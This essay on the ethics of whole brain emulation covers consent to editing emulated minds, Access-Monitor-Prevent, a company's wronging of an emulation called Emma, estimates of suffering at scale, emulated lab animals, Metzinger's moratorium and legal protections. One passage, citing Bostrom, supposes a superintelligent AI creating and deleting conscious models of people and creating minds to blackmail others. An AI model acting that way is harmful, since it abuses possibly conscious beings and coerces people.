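The accountant might volunteer her own copies for these tests. Live Science calls it an open question whether an emulation may agree to a very painful experiment, knowing that the operator will delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. This is unacceptable under current views on self-experimentation, which hold that some experiments are wrong even with consent. The suffering copy also gets nothing in return, since a different copy enjoys the improved life.

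Some precautions could reduce the harm. Researchers could first give a drug to living volunteers, then edit an em only in ways that reproduced effects the volunteers described. They could also stop a trial whenever a copy asked them to. Neither precaution would help with an edit that has no equivalent in a living brain, such as a complete redesign of valence.

### Scanning contented people instead

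A company could avoid most of these problems by copying people who already suffer very little. It wouldn't need to know why they were contented. It would also have decades of evidence, more than for any edit, that someone with that temperament could learn, work and stay out of trouble.

Selection could be very strict, because Hanson expects most ems to be copies of only about a thousand people. Suppose one person in a thousand is contented enough, one in a thousand is productive enough, and the two traits are unrelated. Then one person in a million would have both, or about 8,000 people worldwide. If 1% of them agreed to a scan that destroyed their brain, a company would have 80 people to copy. Contented people have less reason than most to agree, unless they are already dying.

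A contented person's em might not be contented, though, if the contentment depended on children or a garden that the em had lost. Errors in modelling the brain's chemistry could also make a calm person's em anxious. Even a perfect copy of a contented person could suffer, because contented people still grieve.

Selecting a happier person to copy also wouldn't help the accountant if she had herself scanned because she wanted to go on living. It wouldn't suit the clinicians who want emulations for testing psychiatric treatments either, because they would need some that were depressed.

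### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed another way to prevent suffering, which they call Access, Monitor, Prevent. It relies mainly on controlling which digital minds people create and what states those minds enter. It has three steps:

1. **Access.** Developers may create an advanced digital system only if they can tell what it would feel. To qualify, the system must be linked to a normally functioning person by a possible series of small replacements that preserve functional organisation, as in Chalmers's thought experiments. Nobody has to carry out the replacements. By the "dancing qualia" argument, the system's experiences can't then be very different from that person's.
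2. **Monitor.** The developers work out which states the system is likely to enter when people use it.
3. **Prevent.** They keep it out of states that go with suffering in humans. They might do this by protecting it from upsetting events or by changing how it processes them.

The first step limits how developers may edit an emulation. They may not simply remove its pain centre, because the result would no longer match a normally functioning person, and they would no longer know what it felt. If pain-related activity disappeared, the emulation might be comfortable, or it might be suffering in a way that no human brain does.

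The basic version would also rule out the accountant. Saad and Bradley's definition of normal functioning excludes psychiatric disorders, and her severe, lifelong anxiety would probably count as one. They consider relaxing the rule to allow people with such conditions if they can describe their experiences. Even then, the third step would require her operator to keep her out of anxious states. If the operator did this by pausing her whenever she became anxious, she might be paused for most of the day.

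Saad and Bradley admit several limitations. Their rule would exclude nearly all designed AI, including language models, so developers might well refuse to adopt it. Saad and Bradley think it could still reduce suffering if only some places followed it. Developers would also struggle to check whether an emulation passes the first step. They can't build the series of partly replaced brains, because that would mean creating systems before their creation has been approved. They would have to rely on theory, which gets harder as the system gets more complicated. The argument shows only that the emulation's experiences would be similar to a person's, and it conflicts with some versions of integrated information theory.

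Some of the changes Saad and Bradley suggest would allow limited editing. Developers could include people who have taken morphine or ketamine and copy the drug's effects into an emulation. They could also approve a small improvement, such as 1% more memory, and use the improved system as the starting point for the next one. After many rounds, however, developers would know less about what the system felt. Saad and Bradley also consider permitting some suffering if the emulation has a worthwhile life and benefits from the suffering, though they worry that people would gradually come to permit much worse.

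Access, Monitor, Prevent therefore works best for emulations that stay close to humans whose feelings people understand. A relaxed version might allow an edit that gave Cameron's chemistry to the accountant, because Cameron can say what her life is like. Pearce's redesign would be much harder to approve, because nobody has lived with it.

### Changing a mind without its consent

Bradley and Saad are less hopeful in their later paper, which asks whether developers could make an emulation safe and useful without mistreating it. They imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma begins as an incoherent mixture of their minds, and the company adjusts her for millions of subjective years until she thinks clearly and does what it wants. They identify ten ways in which it would probably wrong her:

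| Wrong | What the company does to Emma |
|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, knowing that it will harm her |
| Destruction | Deletes many other versions of her |
| Suffering | Trains and tests her with pain, fear and bereavement |
| Deception | Lets her believe that she has escaped into the real world |
| Brainwashing | Erases beliefs and goals that conflict with its own |
| Surveillance | Monitors all her thoughts and behaviour |
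| Exploitation | Sells her work without paying her fairly |
| Confinement | Keeps her in a sealed laboratory and virtual worlds |
| Stunting | Holds back abilities that it considers dangerous |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no say in the rules she lives under |

They add that the company would have to show it wasn't wronging her in some other way, perhaps through harms that humans can't experience or imagine.

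Bradley and Saad doubt that monitoring would protect Emma from suffering. For much of her training, her brain would be in states that no human brain enters, so neuroscientists might not recognise which ones were painful. The company would also have more reason to prevent signs of suffering than the suffering itself. Disabling her pain centre might reduce her suffering, but they expect it to harm her by making her function less well.

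The company might try to make up for Emma's suffering by giving her a lot of pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply that companies would probably skip this to save money, much as most farmers don't pay to give their animals happy lives. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her. Pleasure for the finished Emma would also do nothing for the versions the company had already deleted.

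The company could instead change what she wants, so that she is happy with how it treats her. The philosopher Steve Petersen imagines a machine that makes people who want above all to serve, and argues that using it would be permissible. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious spacecraft that takes great joy in flying into the Sun to collect data. Bradley and Saad aren't sure that either would be acceptable, particularly if the creature never gets a chance to reconsider its values. They also point out that the company would have to change the values of an existing mind, because nobody could write an emulation's values from scratch as in these examples.

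The company also couldn't easily get Emma's consent. It can't ask her to approve the training that first makes her able to consent. Her consent would also have to be informed, but the safety tests depend on deceiving her. Bradley and Saad think especially strong evidence of consent is needed when a procedure mainly benefits someone else, as when a person gives a kidney to a stranger. And because the company keeps modifying her mind, her agreement at one stage may not hold at the next.

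These objections are strong for Emma but much weaker for the accountant, who is a copy of one adult and so wakes up with her own values and can say what she wants. If she asks her operator to reduce her anxiety, the edit is for her own benefit, and her request resembles a patient's decision to take medication. Saad and Bradley, who proposed Access, Monitor, Prevent, argued that creating any digital mind involves shaping how it thinks, so people who accept creating such minds shouldn't reject all such edits in principle. Their argument is a good defence of treating her anxiety at her request, but it does little to justify making her content to work without pay.

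These two kinds of edit can be hard to tell apart. The accountant is anxious partly because her employer might delete her. The employer could promise not to, or it could edit away her fear, which might well be cheaper. The edit would make her feel better, but she would be in just as much danger and less likely to complain about it.

A Gizmodo article describes rights that its author proposed in 2010 for human-like emulations, including the right to see one's own source code and not to have it changed against one's will. With those rights, the accountant could agree to try an edit for a week if her operator then undid it, left her memories of the week in place and asked whether she wanted it back. She would decide in her original state of mind, knowing what the alternative was like. But she could decide freely only if her employer couldn't delete her for refusing.

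## How emulation could produce suffering at scale

If emulated minds can suffer, emulation could greatly increase suffering in the world, because an operator can copy a mind, speed it up, restart it and run it where nobody else can see.

The first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars to develop, but each copy needs only another computer. Running emulations faster also makes accidents worse, because more experience fits into the time before someone notices. Suppose an emulation gets stuck in a painful state just after a technician leaves at five on Friday, and she finds it at nine on Monday. At a thousand times human speed, it will have experienced 7.3 years of pain. At five times human speed, which early emulations might reach, it will have experienced 13 days.

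An operator could also save an em at the start of a terrible hour and restart it from that point a thousand times. The em would never get used to the pain or die of it, and it couldn't complain about the earlier runs because it wouldn't remember them. Outsiders would find this hard to notice because the em would be a program on a server, with none of the sheds, feed lorries or smell of a factory farm.

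### A billion years of suffering in one year

Suppose *N* ems run at *v* times human speed, there is a probability *p* that ems feel anything, and if they do, they spend a share *s* of their time in severe suffering. The expected amount of severe suffering in a calendar year, measured in subjective years, is

*N* × *v* × *p* × *s*

A billion ems running at a thousand times human speed would live through a trillion subjective years in one calendar year. If they can feel, and spend 0.1% of their time in severe suffering, they would suffer severely for a total of a billion subjective years. At the same share, the world's roughly eight billion people would together suffer severely for eight million years in that calendar year. A share of 0.1% could mean that every em suffers for about a minute and a half each subjective day, or that one em in a thousand suffers all the time.

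*Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) cites an estimate that more than 108 billion people have ever lived. If those people lived 30 years on average, these ems would accumulate as much experience as all of them in a little over three calendar years.

The table keeps the number of ems at a billion and changes the other inputs.

| Case | Speed | Chance that ems feel | Share of time in severe suffering | Expected years of severe suffering |
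|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 1 billion |
| Even chance of feeling | 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 500 million |
| Small chance of feeling | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 million |
| Early emulation speed | 5 | 100% | 0.1% | 5 million |
| More suffering | 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 10 billion |
| Less suffering | 1,000 | 100% | 0.01% | 100 million |
| Slow, doubtful and mostly content | 5 | 10% | 0.01% | 50,000 |

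All four inputs are guesses. A billion is a round number, and the speed comes from Robin Hanson's reasoning about careers. The chance that ems can feel depends on which theory of consciousness is right. We have the least evidence about the share of time spent suffering, because it depends on which moods make ems productive and how their owners behave. The expected figures are averages, but the real total in the third row would be either a billion years or zero.

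The number of ems and their speed aren't independent either, because an hour of an em's experience costs about the same at any speed. The total therefore depends more on the price of a subjective year than on the speed. At $87,500 per subjective hour, a plausible early price, 10<sup>12</sup> subjective years would cost over six million times what the world now produces in a year, so the first emulations couldn't produce suffering on this scale. At $100 per subjective year, the price in one of Scott Alexander's examples, they would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world's current annual output. The price would have to halve about 23 times to fall that far, which would take 57 years if it halved every two and a half years.

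Philosophers also disagree about how to count identical copies. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that two computers running the same painful experience produce twice as much pain as one. Arnold Zuboff holds that they produce a single experience. Working ems would soon have different experiences, so Zuboff's view would hardly change the table. But it would matter a great deal if someone ran the same painful hour of an em's life a thousand times with identical inputs, because on Zuboff's view there would be one hour of pain rather than a thousand.

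### Faulty emulations and laboratory animals

The first emulations to suffer might do so by accident. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to infants engineered with severe mental impairments. He hopes no ethics committee in a democracy would approve creating such infants, but the machines would have nobody to represent them on any committee.

The high cost of running early human emulations would limit this harm. A billion dollars would run one for about 16 months, so a project would have a financial reason to pause a faulty emulation rather than leave it running in distress. Pausing would stop any suffering without destroying the emulation. Anders Sandberg, interviewed by Live Science, thinks it is uncertain whether researchers could store such an emulation and try to make a better version later.

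Emulating animals would be much cheaper. A mouse has about 1/1,200 as many neurons as a person, so a similar model of a mouse might cost about $70 an hour. According to Inverse, Sandberg expects researchers to start with animals such as pond snails and fruit flies, then move on to mice.

MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* describes a researcher entering a drug's chemical composition into an emulated hamster and reading off its pain, nausea and dizziness. The emulation is useful for this only if it reproduces the states in which a living hamster would suffer. Once it works, the laboratory can run it for every drug and dose it wants to test.

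Existing animal law would probably not apply to emulated animals. *The Interests of Digital Minds* explains that in the United Kingdom every experiment on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence, which requires weighing the harms against the benefits. An emulated mouse isn't a living vertebrate. British researchers must also follow the "Three Rs": replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine experiments to hurt them less. A laboratory that switched to emulated mice could claim to have replaced its animals, even if it used a thousand times as many mice and each felt as much as a real one.

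Emulation could also reduce the suffering of laboratory animals. A team could injure one emulated mouse, save a copy, and start every trial from that copy instead of injuring a new animal each time. The team could also stop each run as soon as it had its measurement. If emulated mice turned out to feel nothing, using them in place of living mice would prevent suffering without causing any in the emulations.

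People already use models of animal brains for entertainment. In September 2026 Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, posted that he was training a simulated fly brain, based on the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, to play the shooting game *Doom*. According to Gizmodo (2026), each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, the model's activity controls the player, and the program stimulates two dopamine cells whenever the player takes damage. In living flies, cells of this type respond to electric shocks and teach the fly to avoid whatever came just before.

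The model's wiring and simple firing rules give no good reason to think that it feels anything. But the project shows how casually people treat such models. Wormuth needed no one's permission to wire the model's punishment cells to a game in which it keeps getting shot.

In a journal article quoted by Live Science, Sandberg writes that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a real mouse's tail. That is a reason not to do it even if the emulation feels nothing. The objection doesn't apply to Wormuth, who apparently wanted to see whether the model would learn. With a more complete emulation, someone could cause real pain for an equally innocent reason.

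### Forced labour and stolen copies

Work could produce the most suffering, because employers have a reason to run as many ems as they can profitably use. Metzinger warns that artificial suffering will become commercially attractive as soon as it helps AI systems learn faster. Like pain in animals, the mechanism he describes reliably motivates a system across many kinds of task, and the system can't switch it off.

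Hanson argues that threats work badly in skilled jobs, which is a reason to expect most employers to avoid such methods. But the starting case doesn't require most employers to use pain. If 1% of ems had owners who controlled them with pain, and those ems spent a tenth of their time in severe suffering, such suffering would make up 0.1% of all ems' time.

Someone could also steal an emulation and abuse it in private. Sandberg points out that an emulation could be copied illicitly without anyone detecting it. With a million dollars, an abuser could run a stolen copy for only about eleven hours at $87,500 an hour, but for 10,000 subjective years at $100 a year.

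Private cruelty would still probably cause less total suffering than work. At that price, abusers would have to spend $100 billion a year to cause a billion years of suffering annually. But their victims might have the worst lives of any ems, because an abuser who doesn't need an em's work has no reason to keep it sane.

### Minds inside other computations

Programs built for other purposes could also contain suffering minds. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". He imagines a superintelligent AI that creates trillions of detailed models of people to understand human psychology. It exposes them to different situations, studies their reactions and deletes them once it has learned enough. If the models are detailed enough to be conscious, the AI has used them much as laboratories use rats. It might also create minds so that it can blackmail others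 by threatening to harm them.

Mind crime doesn't require scanning a brain, so it remains possible even if designed AI makes emulation commercially pointless. But an AI would often not need such detailed models. It can use a man's income and past purchases to predict whether he will buy a car, without modelling his neurons. Detailed models would be most useful where these shortcuts fail, such as when predicting how people would react to something no one has experienced.

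In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test that a program passes only if it definitely isn't a person. Many harmless programs could fail the test, as long as no person ever passed it. An AI that ran only programs that passed couldn't commit mind crime against people, though it might still harm simpler minds. Designing the test would require at least a partial theory of what makes something a person, and no such theory is widely trusted.

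### Whether good lives could outweigh the suffering

Brian Tomasik, a researcher who writes about reducing suffering, argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that people should take dangers like these very seriously. A civilisation that spread through space could run far more minds than have lived on Earth. Some might suffer in simulations run for research or entertainment, and others as small parts of larger programs. This could happen without anyone being cruel, because the people in charge might not care, just as most people don't think about insects, or might disagree about which programs can suffer.

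Tomasik also gives some moral weight to very simple systems, and has suggested that even characters in ordinary video games might matter to an extremely small degree. If there are enough such systems, their small weights can dominate the total, which makes his conclusions sensitive to numbers that nobody can measure. His argument doesn't depend on these weights, however, because human emulations would be a serious concern even for someone who thinks game characters don't matter at all.

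Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, emphasises how good such a future could be. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), he describes people who live in virtual worlds without hunger, disease or violence, and who could keep backups in case something killed them. Copying digital people and running them faster would multiply good lives as easily as bad ones. But Karnofsky also warns that whoever controlled the computers could create a dystopia and keep it stable for a very long time.

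Carl Shulman, who has written about digital minds with Bostrom, suggested in 2012 that evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An animal can lose its whole future to a predator in a minute but can't gain nearly as much in the same time. People who design new minds needn't copy this imbalance, but emulations would inherit it because they copy brains that evolved.

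The starting case shows where Tomasik and Karnofsky part. For every year of severe suffering, the ems live 999 other years. Suppose those years are all moderately good, and severe suffering is ten times as bad as a moderately good life is good. If *k* is the extra moral weight someone gives to suffering, the suffering outweighs the happiness only when

10 × *k* > 999

or when *k* is about 100 or more. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would welcome this world. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for another person's agony would reject it, even if the share of suffering were a thousand times smaller. Tomasik leans strongly towards the latter view, and Metzinger openly assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness.

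Doubt about whether ems feel doesn't settle this disagreement, because it reduces expected happiness and expected suffering equally. Tomasik and Karnofsky could both support a law against torturing ems, but they would find it harder to agree on whether to create ems at all.

### Sandberg's rule for researchers

Sandberg (2014) proposed in *Ethics of brain emulations* that, while nobody knows whether emulations feel, researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would therefore get at least the care that a laboratory owes a living mouse.

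According to IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation. Sandberg also recommends virtual painkillers. Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014) describes two questions his paper raises: how to guarantee an emulation a good quality of life, and when it is acceptable to "kill" or "revive" one.

Sandberg's rule makes caution the default. He worries that research teams find it easier to treat a model as "just a simulation", since this creates less work and fewer arguments, and that people resist changing their minds once they have classified something that way. He also thinks a small model can deserve attention. He was concerned about CyberChild, a model by the scientist Rodney Cotterill that had only 21 neurons in each region but linked many regions together.

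Michael Cook, MercatorNet's editor, treats the rule as a reductio ad absurdum. He argues that if caring about suffering leads people to give software enforceable rights, they should question whether they have understood animal rights properly. His argument counts against the rule only if it is absurd that software could suffer, and several serious theories of consciousness imply that an accurate emulation would.

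A more practical weakness is that the rule gives emulations no more protection than their originals. Laboratories already hurt and kill mice, so a team that followed the rule could do the same to emulated mice whenever the experiment seemed important enough. The rule also doesn't limit how many emulated mice there are, and it offers little guidance for minds without an original, such as those in Bostrom's mind-crime example.

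### Metzinger's moratorium

Metzinger wants to prevent such minds from existing until people understand them better, so he calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He fears that machines will cause an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a huge increase in experiences that the beings having them would avoid if they could, as evolution has already done in animals.

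His argument has three main steps:

1. Nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons.
2. Without a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to any kind of hardware, nobody can calculate how large the risk from artificial minds is.
3. Running an incalculable risk of this size is wrong, so the research should stop while people try to reduce their ignorance.

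Governments could lift the ban early or extend it beyond 2050, depending on what researchers learned. To guide that research, Metzinger lists four conditions a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself and have states that feel bad. It must also experience those states as real, without recognising that its own mind constructs them. An accurate human emulation that was conscious would presumably meet all four conditions, so its makers would have to remove at least one to prevent suffering.

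Krzanowski (2024) objects in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* that Metzinger's argument rests on a category mistake, like saying the number two is blue. In his view, Metzinger takes a property of living creatures, applies it to imaginary machines, and draws conclusions about real ones. Krzanowski accepts this as philosophical speculation but not as grounds for restricting an industry. He still agrees with Metzinger's proposal as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development.

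This objection is weaker than it looks. Krzanowski says Metzinger claims that any conscious system will suffer, but Metzinger says only that some might, and he accepts that conscious machines may be centuries away. His argument needs only a realistic possibility that such machines will suffer. People often prepare for things that haven't happened yet, as when engineers build a dam to withstand a flood larger than any on record. The objection is especially weak against emulation, which would copy the workings of a brain that can certainly suffer.

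The practical problems with Metzinger's proposed ban are more serious. He doesn't specify which projects "knowingly risk" creating consciousness. Read strictly, the ban would cover emulated mice and perhaps emulated flies, even though experiments on them might help researchers understand suffering. Metzinger concedes that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to create it. He also warns that a better understanding of suffering could help malicious people cause it.

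A global ban would also be difficult to enforce. In Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), Metzinger says he knows of at least four research groups that have more or less said they will create artificial consciousness if they can. He also served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose members dismissed the subject as science fiction. He concluded that political institutions would not help with risks this uncertain, yet a global ban would depend on those institutions.

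Another objection is that a ban would delay good lives as well as bad ones. But Bostrom argued in 2003 that someone who wants to maximize happiness should accept a delay of more than ten million years in settling space if it cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. By similar reasoning, an optimist could accept a delay of a few decades if it made a good outcome even slightly more likely.

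A ban until 2050 would mainly prevent experiments on emulated animals, since Max Schons's optimistic forecast puts the first mouse emulation in the 2030s and the first human one in the late 2040s. Human emulations probably wouldn't become cheap enough to make mass suffering possible until decades after the ban ended, so the ban would help with that danger only if people used the time to prepare.

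### Legal protection

A legislature could also give ems rights before anyone created them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* gives a short argument for doing so. If one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Some possible AIs would not differ from people in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, which excludes being made of silicon. A biological naturalist could accept this and still deny that ems deserve rights, on the grounds that ems have no feelings and so differ from people psychologically.

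In 2024, however, Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Copying would also complicate any rights that ems received. Sandberg told Live Science that someone could gain extra votes by copying themselves, so lawmakers might have to separate the right not to be tortured from the right to vote.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) examines how the law could protect ems from the people who run them. It starts from the idea that a person is vulnerable to someone who is free to withhold something she needs and can't get from anyone else. An em needs its hardware to exist, so it could remain as dependent as a small child all its life, despite having an adult's mind. Passengers on a plane also depend on other people to survive, but they choose to board, whereas nobody can ask an em for its consent before creating it.

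Sandberg suggests giving ems strict privacy and either ownership or legal protection of the hardware that runs them, because that hardware is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines could make theft harder. Chomanski replies that the officials who enforced these laws would be as imperfect as the scientists and owners they supervised. He also doubts that review boards would work, because there is little solid evidence that existing ones protect research subjects. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most.

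He proposes competition instead. Ems could pay private agencies to protect them, switch to a better agency if one failed, or choose which country's laws to live under. The prospect of tax revenue would then give countries a reason to treat ems well.

Hiring a protection agency might work for a successful em lawyer, but not for the ems who most need protection. An em that earned $13 an hour and cost $12.50 to run would have 50 cents an hour for protection and everything else. An enslaved em would have no income, and a stolen copy couldn't contact an agency. The agency might also need control over an em's hardware to protect it, and that control would let the agency harm the em.

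Emulated animals couldn't hire anyone, so Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. People would then have a financial reason to look for abuse. He admits that they could also profit from abuse continuing until they had a case.

Someone has to discover the abuse before anyone can sue. Chomanski suggests that agencies might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. This would easily expose a company running a billion fast ems, because it would need so much hardware. But if an em cost $100 a year to run, a single stolen copy would use too little electricity to be detected this way.
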